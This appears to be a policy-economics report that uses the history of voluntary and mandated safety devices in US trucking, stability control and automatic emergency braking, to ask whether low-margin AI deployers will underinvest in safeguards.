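# Will low-margin AI deployers underinvest in safety? Evidence from trucking

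## The question and the economics of paying for safety

Most companies that sell an AI product did not train the model inside it. They pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to one, add their own instructions and branding, and sell the result as a homework tutor, a talking toy or an airline help desk. A model developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer is a firm that offers or uses a product built on an AI model, usually one that another company made. There are many deployers and few leading developers, and in the cheaper parts of the market, deployers' products look much alike.

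The law often lets AI deployers decide how much to spend on safeguards, which are features or practices that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as content filters, age checks, testing before release or human review of outputs. Will deployers in crowded, cost-driven markets pay for safeguards that nobody requires? Their own record covers only a few years, which is too short to settle much, but road freight has a far longer one.

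A carrier is a company that moves freight by truck. American carriers buy their trucks from a few manufacturers, much as deployers buy model access from a few developers. Carriers compete hard on price, and when they spend less on safety, the person killed may be a stranger in another vehicle. Over several decades, they have also had to decide whether to buy a series of optional safety devices. They bought some voluntarily, did not buy others until a regulator intervened, and opposed a few.

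### The structure of US trucking

The number of carriers depends on what counts as one. *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026) reports more than 1.2 million active motor carriers, based on federal data. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the largest trade group, counts only carriers that own or lease at least one tractor, the front unit that pulls a trailer. Its total is nearly 580,000, which PitchBook (2026) also uses. Oliver Wyman's *Owner-Operators’ Outsized Impact On US Trucking Rates* counts 385,000 after removing government operators, non-freight operators and firms without a tractor from the federal census.

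Most of these firms are tiny. According to ATA (2025), 91.5% have ten trucks or fewer, and 99.3% have fewer than 100. In this report, a small carrier has fewer than 50 trucks unless a study defines it differently. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025) cites ATA figures showing that 52.9% of firms have a single truck. Many of those are owner-operators, drivers who own the truck and run it as a business. FleetOwner's previous edition put the single-truck share at 66.2%, and a drop that large in one year looks more like a change in how firms were counted than a change in the industry.

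Fleets of five or more trucks make up less than 20% of carriers but run most of the trucks, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025* (2025). A safety device could therefore reach most trucks on the road even if most carriers had never bought one.

The suppliers are far more concentrated. AlphaLoops' *Fleet Equipment & Manufacturers Analysis* (2026), a data vendor's tally of federal records, puts Freightliner at 30.0% of registered trucks and Kenworth at 13.3%. Brand shares understate the concentration because Kenworth's parent company also makes Peterbilt.

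ATA itself attributes carriers' intense competition and low margins to the industry's fragmentation. The usual source for those margins is *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), an annual survey by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's not-for-profit research body. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The averages below come from TTNews' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds*.

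| Sector | What it hauls | Margin, 2024 | Margin, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less-than-truckload (LTL) | Many customers' shipments in one trailer | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Tank | Liquids and gases | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Refrigerated | Chilled and frozen goods | below 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Truckload | One customer's freight per trailer | −2.3% | 0.4% |
| Flatbed | Loads on an open deck | 0.4% | −0.5% |

Margins vary by fleet size as well as sector. In the release announcing the survey, ATRI (2026) described only LTL carriers and fleets with more than 1,000 trucks as having healthy margins.

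To see what 0.4% means, take the average truckload carrier, with costs of $2.21 a mile. It keeps a little under one cent of profit per mile. At the survey's average of 85,991 miles a year, that is roughly $760 per truck. (The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the per-mile cost leaves out some overheads.)

The survey is a better guide to the typical large carrier than to the typical carrier. Firms with fewer than five trucks were 16% of respondents, according to Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high*, though they are more than four-fifths of all carriers. The biggest group of respondents had between 251 and 1,000 trucks, and truckload firms were under-represented (Lockridge 2026, *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession*). The surveyed trucks were also newer, averaging 3.6 years old, while AlphaLoops puts the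 average truck on the federal register at about ten.

2025 was also a bad year in a long slump. Overdrive reports that by the second quarter of 2026, prices for one-off loads had risen to about $3.05 a mile after fuel, above the roughly $2.95 a carrier would need to match its profits at the pandemic peak. So "low-margin" describes most of trucking much of the time, with large exceptions for LTL, the biggest fleets and boom years.

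### When a safety device pays for itself

Suppose a carrier is deciding whether to put a safety device on a truck. Let *c* be what the device costs over its life, Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and *H* the harm that such an accident does, in dollars. The firm bears only a share *s* of that harm. The device may also bring side benefits *b*, such as lower repair bills. A firm that looks only to its own costs buys when

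*c* ≤ *s*·Δ*p*·*H* + *b*

Society as a whole gains when

*c* ≤ Δ*p*·*H* + *b*

The two right-hand sides differ by (1 − *s*)·Δ*p*·*H*, which is the external harm the device would prevent on average. External harm is harm that the firm's choice makes more or less likely, but that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for. If the device's cost is between the two right-hand sides, the device is worth having but the firm does not install it.

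An invented example shows the disagreement. A collision-warning device costs $3,000 over five years. It lowers the truck's chance of a serious crash in that time from 1.5% to 1% and saves the carrier $500 in minor repairs. A serious crash does $1 million of harm. The carrier bears $300,000 of this through a wrecked truck, lost work, an insurance deductible and higher premiums. The people in the other car, public hospitals and other policyholders bear the remaining $700,000.

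The device is worth $2,000 to the carrier (0.3 × 0.005 × $1,000,000 + $500) but costs $3,000, so the carrier declines. It is worth $5,500 to society as a whole (0.005 × $1,000,000 + $500). Each truck without the device therefore leaves society $2,500 worse off, but a carrier would lose $1,000 by installing it.

The carrier would install the device if the price fell to $2,000, the side benefits rose to $1,500, or the carrier's share of the harm rose from 30% to 50%. At a price of $6,000, both conditions would fail, and leaving the device off would be the right choice for everybody. A low adoption rate therefore does not prove underinvestment without information on the device's cost and effect.

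The firm also acts on what it believes about Δ*p*, which may be wrong. Discussing guards that stop cars sliding under trailers, ATA's president, Chris Spear, told a Senate subcommittee that safety investments need to be "justified by concrete data showing a benefit to fleet safety" (*Statement of Chris Spear*, 2026). A big fleet can produce such data itself. With the numbers above, 1,000 trucks would have about 15 serious crashes in five years without the device and 10 with it, a difference that a safety manager might well notice. Over the same period, a carrier with ten trucks has an 86% chance of no serious crash without the device and a 90% chance with it, so it will learn almost nothing about the device's benefit from its own experience.

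*s* also varies between carriers. ATRI found that fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in insurance premiums, another 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insurance, and 3.6 cents in litigation. A fleet that pays so much of its own losses keeps much of the savings when it avoids a crash. Small fleets pay more per mile in premiums, but a high premium gives them an incentive to buy the device only if the insurer lowers it for carriers that do.

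### Where thin margins come in

The profit margin appears in neither condition. A device that returns $4,000 on an outlay of $3,000 is a good purchase for a carrier that earns 0.4% on its revenue and for one that earns 11.6%. A device that returns $2,000 is a bad purchase for both. What drives the gap between private and public interest is *s*, and a very profitable firm that bears 30% of the harm has the same reason to leave the device off as a struggling one. It would be a mistake, then, to go straight from "these firms make little money" to "these firms will skimp on safety". Trucking does spend on safety: $14 billion a year, by the ATA survey from 2022 that Spear cited, up more than 40% on the 2015 survey. (Spear did not say how much of this the law required.)

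Thin margins could still matter, for example because years of low profits leave a firm with few assets. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. It will not pay the part of a court award that exceeds them, so its *s* is lower. ATRI observes that plaintiffs demand more from large fleets because these generally have higher net values, which suggests that lawyers already consider how much a firm can pay.

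Credit is another. The buyer pays for a device today but recovers the money over years, so the device's value depends on the buyer's interest rate. For example, a second hypothetical device costs $3,000 and saves its owner $800 a year for five years. To a firm that borrows at 8%, those savings are worth about $3,190 today, so it buys the device. To a firm that borrows at 20%, they are worth about $2,390, so it does not, even though the device would prevent the same harm.

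Some firms use a cruder test, the payback period, which is the time a device takes to save its buyer what it cost. Here it is three years and nine months. A carrier that requires payback within two years will not buy the device, even if it can borrow cheaply. That may be rational for an owner who is unsure of still being in business in year three, or who plans to sell the truck by then and doubts that the next owner will pay extra for the device.

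Weak finances also delay the purchase of new trucks and any safety devices that come with them. In 2025 the average mileage at which carriers replaced a truck rose by nearly 50,000, to 633,772. Small fleets spent less on equipment than the year before, while truckload fleets with more than 1,000 trucks spent 16.1% more. Spear blamed the 12% federal excise tax, which adds around $24,000 to the price of a new truck and, in ATA's view, forces companies to put off upgrades. ATA has an interest in this explanation because it wants Congress to repeal the tax. ATRI gives another reason: there was so little freight to haul that many of the trucks carriers already had were parked. Small truckload fleets typically rely on cheaper used equipment, so their safety devices are often the ones that a larger carrier chose years earlier.

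Suppose a carrier fits the $3,000 collision-warning device despite the $1,000 loss. Over five years of average mileage, the loss comes to less than a quarter of a cent a mile. But the average truckload carrier earned only about nine-tenths of a cent a mile in 2025, so the loss would take roughly a quarter of its profit. If the carrier raised its prices to recover the money, a competitor without the device could undercut it. For an LTL carrier with an 11.6% margin, the same loss would take less than 1% of profit. That carrier would still lose money on the device, but it could more easily afford to.

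However, competition puts a carrier that buys a safety device at a disadvantage only when the device costs more than it returns. When a device more than pays for itself, the carrier that has it has lower costs and can undercut its rivals. Hard competition should spread such devices quickly, provided that carriers can finance them and believe the figures. A low-margin market should therefore adopt safeguards that save money and leave out those whose benefits go mostly to strangers, and it should leave out the second group more consistently than a market where firms have profit to spare.

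### Buyers who cannot see safety

Customers could change this result by paying more for a safe supplier, which they will do if they care about safety and can tell which suppliers are safe. The extra revenue counts towards *b*. If they cannot tell, they offer safe and unsafe suppliers the same price, and a firm that spent money on safety earns no extra revenue from it.

A freight shipper sees a price, a delivery time and perhaps a federal safety record, which is a poor guide. Many people in the industry now put less weight on the safety ratings from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that makes the rules for trucking companies. Shippers and brokers (the middlemen who match loads with trucks) do consult the government's roadside inspection data, but one critic in Overdrive's *FMCSA safety ratings fall off a cliff* complained that many of them use it inappropriately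 and turn away carriers that are perfectly safe. The complaint does show that some buyers care enough about safety to act on a bad signal. But even a shipper with perfect information will think first of its own freight. Other people on the road are not its customers, and unless a court can make the shipper pay for harm to them, it has little reason to pay extra to protect them.

With chatbots, by contrast, the person at risk is often the user or the buyer's child, so the buyer has good reason to want safeguards but no easy way to see them. A filter or a crisis procedure matters in only a few conversations out of many thousands, and a parent who tries out a talking toy for ten minutes will probably never trigger one. Two products can sound equally fluent even if one deployer tested for months and the other did not test at all. People who use an airline's help desk do not even choose the chatbot,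 because the airline chooses it for them. Better information might therefore do more for safety in companion apps and toys, where buyers want the protection, than it has done in freight.

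## Electronic stability control in heavy trucks

A rollover usually wrecks the truck and may kill its driver, so a carrier has its own reasons to prevent one. Electronic stability control (ESC), which slows a truck that is about to tip over or skid, should be easier to sell to carriers than a device that protects only other road users. *Electronic stability control mandate kicks in* (Abt, 2017) dates the first widely available American system to 2005, when the brake maker Bendix launched one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets standards for new vehicles, did not require ESC on new trucks until 2017, so for twelve years buyers could choose whether to get it.

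### How the system works

A truck that rounds a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. Above a certain sideways acceleration, the wheels on the inside of the bend lift and the truck rolls over. Heavy trucks carry their weight high, so on a dry road a loaded truck tends to tip before it skids.

NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015), describes two versions of the technology. The cheaper one, roll stability control, deals only with tipping. A computer measures speed and sideways acceleration, estimates the truck's mass from how hard the engine is working, and calculates how much sideways acceleration the truck can take. As the truck nears that limit, the computer cuts engine power and applies the brakes on the tractor's drive wheels and the trailer.

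The full system, ESC, adds two sensors. One measures the angle of the steering wheel, which shows where the driver wants to go, and the other measures how fast the truck is turning. If the two don't match, the truck is skidding. If the truck is ploughing straight on in a right-hand bend, the system brakes the right rear wheel, which pulls the nose to the right. If the truck is turning too sharply, the system brakes the left front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the left. The steering sensor also helps prevent rollovers, because the driver turns the wheel before the sideways force builds up, so the computer can react sooner.

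Neither full ESC nor the roll-only system can do much for a truck that enters a bend far too fast or whose load shifts. NHTSA counted only loss-of-control crashes and "untripped" rollovers, which begin without the truck hitting a kerb or other obstacle. It estimated that ESC prevents 40% to 56% of these rollovers and 14% of the loss-of-control crashes, while the roll-only system prevents 37% to 53% and 2%. The estimates came from simulations and from experts who reviewed individual crashes, because too few trucks had the systems to compare real crash rates.

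### Who bought it voluntarily

*FMVSS No. 136 Electronic Stability Control Systems On Heavy Vehicles* (2012), NHTSA's preliminary analysis, estimated that 14% of new tractors had ESC in 2009. By 2012 the share was about 26%, and another 16% had the roll-only system, leaving about 58% with neither.

Tank truck carriers and large fleets bought stability systems earlier than most of the industry. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported in 2012 that tank truck carriers typically put the systems on all their new equipment. These carriers had more to gain because liquid sloshes in a half-full tank and makes a rollover more likely. That year, ATRI collected data from 14 large and mid-size carriers with 135,712 trucks between them, and about 80% of the trucks had one system or the other. NHTSA thought that carriers with stability systems had been more willing to respond, which is likely,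 but the contrast with small firms is still striking.

The evidence on small firms comes from a study that FMCSA sponsored. Murray, Pickett and Flanigan (2016), in *Onboard Safety Systems/Trucking Industry Demographics*, surveyed 44 carriers, of which 25 had fewer than 50 trucks and the rest no more than 250. They asked about stability control, lane-departure warnings and collision warnings. More than 88% of the carriers had no experience with any of the three, and only two carriers used stability control. (The survey table lists 41 of the 44 as having no experience, which would be 93%.)

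The researchers also interviewed 20 carriers about what would decide a purchase. Small fleets ranked cost first, while medium, large and very large fleets all ranked accident reduction first. This evidence is thin because it includes only three small fleets, which mentioned cost three times and accident reduction once. Cost also mattered to the six medium fleets, which mentioned it four times and accident reduction six times.

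FMCSA published the study in 2016, but the researchers gathered the data in 2008 and 2009, during a deep recession and only a few years after ESC reached the market. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what small carriers knew or wanted by the time of the rule.

A preference for cheapness is also only one possible explanation for the ranking. Prices fell with order size, so small carriers faced higher prices. They also had less evidence from their own trucks. All the very large fleets that used the devices had run their own trials. One of the study's expert advisers remarked that small fleet owners may see no need for these systems if they have never had a rollover.

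NHTSA projected that without a rule, 33.9% of new tractors would have ESC in 2018 and 21.3% would have the roll-only system, leaving 44.8% with neither. The projection is shaky because it conflicts with NHTSA's statement that it expected ESC's share to grow by about 15% a year. At that rate, the share would have risen from 26.2% in 2012 to roughly 61% in 2018, while 33.9% implies growth of only about 4.4% a year. At the higher share, the rule would have changed far fewer trucks, and both its costs and its benefits would have been smaller.

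Sales reports point towards the higher number. *NHTSA Issues Truck Electronic-Stability Rule* (Cullen, 2015) cites a Bendix executive who put sales at three full systems for every roll-only system, up from three for every two in earlier years. NHTSA still projected a ratio of about three to two for 2018. When the rule took effect in August 2017, the same executive told Abt that every major North American manufacturer of heavy trucks offered ESC as standard on most models. Bendix sells the system, so it had reason to stress its popularity. Manufacturers had also known since 2012 that a rule was probably coming, so some of this growth may have been early compliance.

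### What the rule cost and what it saved

To estimate the cost of ESC, NHTSA commissioned a study that took vehicles' systems apart and priced the components. A tractor that already had antilock brakes needed about $549 of extra parts, $33 of labour to tune the system and $3 for a warning lamp, or $585 in all. Upgrading from the roll-only system cost $194. NHTSA multiplied these figures by the number of new vehicles that would otherwise have lacked ESC. All amounts are in 2013 dollars.

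| New vehicles in a year | Number | Added cost each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tractors that would have ESC anyway (33.9%) | 50,850 | $0 | $0 |
| Tractors that would have the roll-only system (21.3%) | 31,950 | $194 | $6.2 million |
| Tractors that would have neither (44.8%) | 67,200 | $585 | $39.3 million |
| Large buses without ESC (20%) | 440 | $269 | $0.1 million |
| **All** | | | **$45.6 million** |

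In return, NHTSA expected the rule to prevent 1,424 to 1,759 crashes, 40 to 49 deaths and 505 to 649 injuries a year. It estimated economic savings of $33.3 million to $42.1 million from avoiding costs such as medical care, legal costs, property damage and traffic delays. It valued the avoided deaths and injuries at another $424 million to $528 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Both estimates discount future benefits at 3% a year.

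On average, even a carrier that collected all the economic savings from stability control, including the time other drivers saved by avoiding traffic jams, would have lost a little money on it. More than nine-tenths of the benefit is the value of life and health.

NHTSA divided the benefits by type of loss, not by who pays, so that nine-tenths is not necessarily external harm and does not show that ESC failed to pay for carriers. When a truck kills or injures someone, the carrier and its insurer may pay a settlement that covers much more than medical bills. Many rollover victims are truck drivers themselves. ATA's Dave Osiecki, quoted by Cullen, cited an NHTSA report to Congress that ranked rollover and ejection from the cab as the greatest threats to truck drivers' safety. A carrier that loses a driver has to compensate the family and find a replacement, and an owner-operator's own life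 is at stake.

We can do a rough test using the previous section's *s*, the share of the harm that the carrier bears. The two parts of the benefit total $458 million to $571 million, and the cost is $45.6 million, so carriers as a group would break even if *s* were 8% to 10%. That share is low, and many carriers probably bore at least that much.

However, they paid more than NHTSA's later estimate of $585. In 2012 Heavy Duty Trucking put the price of ESC at $1,800 to $2,300 before discounts, at least three times that estimate. At three times the cost, the break-even share rises to between 24% and 30%. The savings are also spread over the truck's whole life, so a first owner who sells it after a few years may get only some of them.

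An earlier study by ATRI and FMCSA, summarised by Murray and colleagues, estimated carriers' return on roll stability systems. It found a payback period of 6 to 30 months and a return of $1.66 to $9.36 per dollar spent. In one central case the payback period was 26 months, slightly too long for a carrier that requires payback within two years. Because the study assumed effectiveness rates and did not cover ESC, it can only suggest that stability control was a good purchase for many carriers and a marginal one for others. The partial uptake by 2012 is consistent with this.

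Owner-operators would both pay for electronic stability control and benefit from it personally. At a truck show in 2009, Murray and colleagues asked 112 people what they thought of onboard safety devices. Owner-operators were mildly positive, but less so than employee drivers, who face the same danger. The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that employee drivers do not have to buy the equipment.

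### The dispute over the cheaper system

By 2012 few large companies opposed stability control itself. ATA supported a mandate but wanted the roll-only system to satisfy it. Schneider, a large carrier, told NHTSA that it had considered ESC and expected it to add negligible benefit at a much higher cost. Opposition came mainly from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and individual truckers. The association preferred driver training and traffic enforcement, and warned that higher prices would keep old trucks on the road or put firms out of business. NHTSA calculated that the added cost would reduce sales by 101 tractors a year out of 150,000.

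ATA's position makes sense if its larger members had already bought stability systems. A mandate would then cost them little and make their competitors spend the same money. A mandate for ESC specifically would have cost them more, because many of their trucks had the roll-only version.

NHTSA's figures show why a carrier and a regulator could disagree about upgrading from the roll-only system to ESC. Requiring only the roll-only system would have cost $26.4 million a year and brought economic savings of $21.4 million to $30.1 million, so it might have paid for itself even with no value placed on lives. Requiring ESC instead cost another $19 million and added only about $12 million in economic savings, but the additional deaths and injuries it avoided were worth about $164 million. Most of the benefit of upgrading therefore came from avoiding deaths and injuries, and carriers would receive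 only part of that benefit.

The evidence on effectiveness was also in dispute, and both sides had a stake in it. FleetOwner's *ATRI study contradicts NHTSA findings on ESC* (2012) reported ATRI's conclusion that the roll-only system prevented more rollovers and jackknifes than ESC. NHTSA called such results "illogical", since ESC does everything the roll-only system does. It also pointed out two serious flaws in the study: ATRI had revealed its hypothesis on the survey form and had not checked whether the groups of trucks were otherwise alike. But in NHTSA's own tests, one roll-only system had matched or slightly outperformed ESC under some conditions, because its maker had set it to brake harder.

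Bendix reassessed the crashes behind NHTSA's estimate and rated ESC 78% effective overall, compared with 47% for the roll-only system. NHTSA rejected that analysis as biased towards ESC. A carrier trying to use evidence to choose between the systems in 2012 would have had trouble finding a neutral assessment.

ATA also argued that different trucks needed different systems. NHTSA replied that a tractor may pull box trailers, flatbeds and tankers during its life, and its manufacturer cannot know which. The agency therefore required ESC on all tractors.

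### What the standard requires

The standard defines the equipment and sets a driving test. Under the definition, the system must be able to brake wheels individually, control the trailer's brakes, reduce engine power and correct both kinds of skid. It must also detect its own faults and light a warning lamp.

In the driving test, called the J-turn, a driver takes a fully loaded tractor with a test trailer from a straight track into a curve with a radius of 150 feet (46 metres) at 30 mph or more. The system must slow the truck to 29 mph within three seconds of entering the curve and to 28 mph within four. At 30 mph on this curve, the sideways acceleration is about 0.4 g, roughly the rollover limit for a typical loaded truck with a high centre of gravity. Because sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed, slowing from 30 to 28 mph reduces it by 13%.

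The rule includes no driving test for skids. NHTSA had been unable to devise one for a truck that ploughs straight on instead of turning, the most common loss of control in heavy vehicles. It had proposed a test for the opposite kind of skid, but dropped it as too expensive for a partial check. The rule therefore relies on its definition of stability control to cover skids, and a manufacturer could in principle weaken its skid control and still pass the J-turn test. NHTSA's estimate for loss-of-control crashes assumes that future systems will be as good as those already on sale.

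Most three-axle tractors had to comply from August 2017. Other tractors, including those for unusually heavy work, got two more years for design and testing. Drivers may not switch ESC off above 20 km/h (12.4 mph). Several commenters on the proposal wanted an off-switch for snow and ice, but NHTSA thought they had confused ESC with traction control, which limits wheelspin when a truck pulls away. Manufacturers may still provide an off-switch for traction control.

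The rule covers only new vehicles. NHTSA judged it impractical to add ESC to existing trucks because a technician would have to calibrate it to each truck's engine and brakes. The average registered truck is about ten years old, so many trucks on the road in 2026 were built before the rule applied. The delay also affects newer devices such as automatic emergency braking, which works best on a truck that stability control keeps steady.

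### An earlier rule that came too soon

NHTSA had once required a braking technology before it was ready. A standard that took effect in 1975 required trucks to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels, which in practice meant fitting electronic antilock brakes. The early systems were unreliable. PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, challenged the standard together with trade groups. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court struck down the stopping-distance and wheel-lock requirements for trucks and trailers. The judges found that NHTSA had not shown that the equipment was reliable in everyday use, and that requiring it might have made the roads more dangerous.

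After the premature first rule, heavy vehicles had no antilock requirement for almost two decades. NHTSA restored the requirement in 1995, ordering antilock brakes on tractors built from March 1997 and on trailers and other heavy vehicles with air brakes built from March 1998.

The ESC rule had a much firmer basis. By the time NHTSA proposed it in 2012, Bendix and its only competitor, Meritor Wabco, had supplied more than 325,000 systems, according to company figures reported in Heavy Duty Trucking. The antilock mandate had also made ESC cheaper to add, because every new tractor already had the wheel sensors, valves and control unit that ESC shares with antilock brakes. NHTSA's cost study valued these shared parts at about $770 per tractor.

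### Results since 2017

NHTSA has checked its expectations for ESC against crash records for cars and other light vehicles, which had to have it by the 2012 model year. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used data from 2013 to 2015 and estimated that ESC made a light vehicle about 52% less likely to have a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover. That estimate does not apply to trucks, which are much heavier, bend in the middle and tip more easily. No comparable evaluation of the truck rule appears to have been published, so the figure of 40 to 49 lives saved a year is still a forecast from 2015.

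## Automatic emergency braking in heavy trucks

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a truck's brakes when the truck is about to hit the vehicle ahead. It mainly protects people outside the truck, because when a truck runs into the back of a much lighter car, the people in the car are usually hurt worse. Stability control also protects the truck's driver. US agencies have promoted AEB for heavy trucks without requiring it, so since 2007 carriers have been free to choose whether to buy it.

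NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), a proposed rule, counts about 60,000 crashes a year in which a vehicle over 10,000 pounds hit another from behind. Between 2017 and 2019, these crashes killed 388 people and injured about 30,000 each year. The 17% of crashes that happened above 55 mph accounted for 89% of the deaths, so a system that worked only in slow traffic would save few lives.

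### From warnings to full braking

A radar on the front of the truck measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. A computer uses these to work out how many seconds remain before a collision. If there is too little time, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react, it brakes.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Research and Testing to Accelerate Voluntary Adoption of Automatic Emergency Braking* (2020), written by Virginia Tech Transportation Institute researchers for FMCSA, describes the early history. Truck radar systems of the 1990s could not apply the brakes. In 2007 Meritor Wabco introduced a system that could, and in 2009 Bendix followed with one that worked only while cruise control was on. Both used about a third of the truck's braking capacity, enough to slow it by roughly 15 mph in two seconds. By 2012 both makers offered systems that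 were always available and used two-thirds of capacity, enough to slow the truck by roughly 26 mph in two seconds. These still did not brake for stationary objects. Bendix's 2015 system did, with full braking power and a camera to help the radar identify what was ahead.

In recent NHTSA track tests, automatic emergency braking usually stopped a 2021 Freightliner short of a stationary target when the truck approached at 40 to 85 km/h (25 to 53 mph). At lower and higher speeds, the truck slowed down but still hit the target.

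### How many trucks have it

The take rate is the share of new trucks sold with a given optional device. The Virginia Tech researchers estimated it for class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, which starts at 33,000 pounds.

| Year | New class 8 trucks sold | Estimated take rate | Estimated AEB systems sold to date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 94,790 | 1% | 948 |
| 2010 | 107,140 | 3% | 4,162 |
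| 2011 | 171,350 | 5% | 12,730 |
| 2012 | 194,710 | 10% | 32,201 |
| 2013 | 193,010 | 15% | 61,152 |
| 2014 | 220,340 | 20% | 105,220 |
| 2015 | 248,730 | 30% | 179,839 |
| 2016 | 192,520 | 40% | 256,847 |
| 2017 | 192,252 | 50% | 352,973 |

The yearly take rates are extrapolations. The researchers had sales totals from Wabco and Bendix for early 2017, and Daimler's statement that buyers chose AEB on 59% of its newest Freightliner model and 25% of the older one. From these they estimated a plausible path back to almost zero in 2009. The totals support slow growth that later sped up, but they cannot confirm the rate for any single year. An industry estimate from 2013 put AEB on 8% to 10% of trucks. That is well below the 15% in the table if it refers to new trucks, and about four times what the table implies if it refers to all trucks on the road.

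Only 12.8% of the 2.75 million class 8 trucks on the road had AEB in 2017, even though half of new trucks were equipped with it. Carriers bought about 192,000 new trucks that year, or 7% of the total. At that pace, it would take about 14 years for every truck to have AEB, even if all new trucks came with it.

No industry-wide figure for the share of new trucks sold with AEB in 2024, 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. One sign of further growth is the size of a federal investigation that covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. If all of them have AEB, Daimler alone sold about 70% as many systems in those six model years as the whole industry had sold by 2017.

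### Evidence that it prevents crashes

The largest study of real crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* (Teoh, 2021) used video and mileage records from SmartDrive, which sells camera-based safety programmes to fleets. According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), the data covered 62 carriers, about 2,000 crashes and more than 2 billion miles between 2017 and 2019. Teoh compared trucks from the same carriers, which removes many of the differences between careful and careless companies.

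Trucks with AEB had 41% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than trucks without any such system, and 12% fewer crashes of all kinds. Trucks with only a driver warning system did at least as well, with reductions of 44% and 22%. IIHS had not expected this, because AEB works much better than a warning alone in cars, and suggested that truck drivers may respond differently or that the carriers' systems varied.

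The 12% reduction is also more than AEB could easily achieve by itself. In Land Line's *Can front crash prevention systems reduce truck rear-end crashes?*, an analyst at the research foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) pointed out that only 11% of the crashes in the study involved a truck rear-ending another vehicle. Preventing 41% of those crashes would cut the total by roughly 5%. Teoh suspected that some of the trucks also had other safety devices, which could explain part of the remaining reduction.

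OOIDA, whose magazine published the article, also complained that AEB had braked in only 26% of the rear-end crashes, but that figure leaves out any crashes AEB prevented. Its stronger objection was that the study left out drivers' experience, the weather and the length of haul. If carriers give their newest trucks to their best drivers, some of AEB's apparent benefit is due to those drivers' skill.

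Other estimates of the reduction in crashes range from 16% to 69%. The Virginia Tech researchers summarise simulations based on track tests, which suggested that AEB would prevent 16% of rear-end crashes with the early systems, 28% with systems that also braked for stationary objects, and 40% with stronger braking. Schneider, a carrier with more than 10,000 trucks, reported 69% fewer collisions after it began to adopt AEB. Suppliers called such results typical, but a before-and-after figure from a company that takes safety seriously may also reflect training and other equipment. A carrier trying to predict how much AEB would help its own trucks could therefore find respectable sources for very different figures.

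### The return for a ten-truck carrier

The Virginia Tech institute built a calculator to help fleets estimate the return on safety devices, and the 2020 study illustrates it with a ten-truck carrier. The carrier pays $2,500 per truck for AEB and borrows the money for three years at 7%. It has had one crash in five years, and its crash costs average $28,394 a year. If AEB prevents 28% of those costs, it saves the carrier $7,950 a year.

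| Over five years | Ten trucks | Per truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash costs avoided | $39,752 | $3,975 |
| Cost of AEB | $21,961 | $2,196 |
| Net gain | $17,792 | $1,779 |

The cost includes interest, driver training and maintenance. It is still below the $25,000 purchase price because the calculator subtracts the tax the carrier saves by writing off the equipment. Each dollar spent returns $1.81, and the calculator gives a payback period of 29 months. (Dividing the total cost by the yearly saving gives 33.)

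The example assumes that the carrier is self-insured and pays the full cost of its crashes, so its share of the harm, *s*, is 100%. The purchase breaks even when *s* × $39,752 = $21,961, or when *s* is about 55%. A carrier that bears less than that loses money. At 30%, it saves $11,926 and loses about $10,000 overall, or $1,000 per truck. The purchase is still worthwhile for everyone taken together, because it avoids the full $39,752 in crash costs regardless of who would have paid them.

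For a carrier with ordinary insurance, whether AEB pays off depends largely on how quickly the insurer lowers the premium. Suppose the insurer pays 80% of crash costs and, after three years, cuts the premium by the amount AEB saves the insurer. The carrier saves $1,590 a year for the first three years and $7,950 a year for the next two, about $20,700 in all, and narrowly loses money. If the insurer cut the premium after two years instead, the carrier would come out about $5,000 ahead.

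Some of the other assumptions are generous. For example, the calculator uses a 35% tax rate, but the federal corporate rate has been 21% since 2018. At 21%, the tax saving falls by $3,500 and the break-even share rises to about 64%.

The 28% also applies only to rear-end crashes, so the single crash in the example must be a rear-end crash. In the IIHS data, trucks had roughly one such crash per 9 million miles. Ten trucks that each drive the 85,991 miles a year in ATRI's survey would take about ten years to cover that distance, but the example assumes one crash in five years. With half as many crashes, even the self-insured carrier would lose a little money. The comparison is rough because the IIHS study left out minor crashes and covered only major highways, where rear-end crashes may be less common.

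Newer AEB systems probably prevent more than 28% of rear-end crashes. At the 41% Teoh found, the savings would be about $58,200 and the break-even share would fall to 38%. AEB therefore looks worth buying for a large fleet that pays for its own crashes, but doubtful for many small carriers that don't.

### Why carriers held back

The Virginia Tech researchers interviewed suppliers, truck manufacturers, insurers and fleets, and in July 2018 held a discussion with an ATA technical group of about 30 fleets. Return on investment came up in every interview as the main barrier to adoption. A full package could cost as much as $5,000, and the benefit was avoiding a crash that might never have happened anyway. Three of the ATA fleets answered a more detailed survey, but none could say how many crashes AEB had prevented. Only two reported what they had paid, and one's price was 50% higher than the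 other's.

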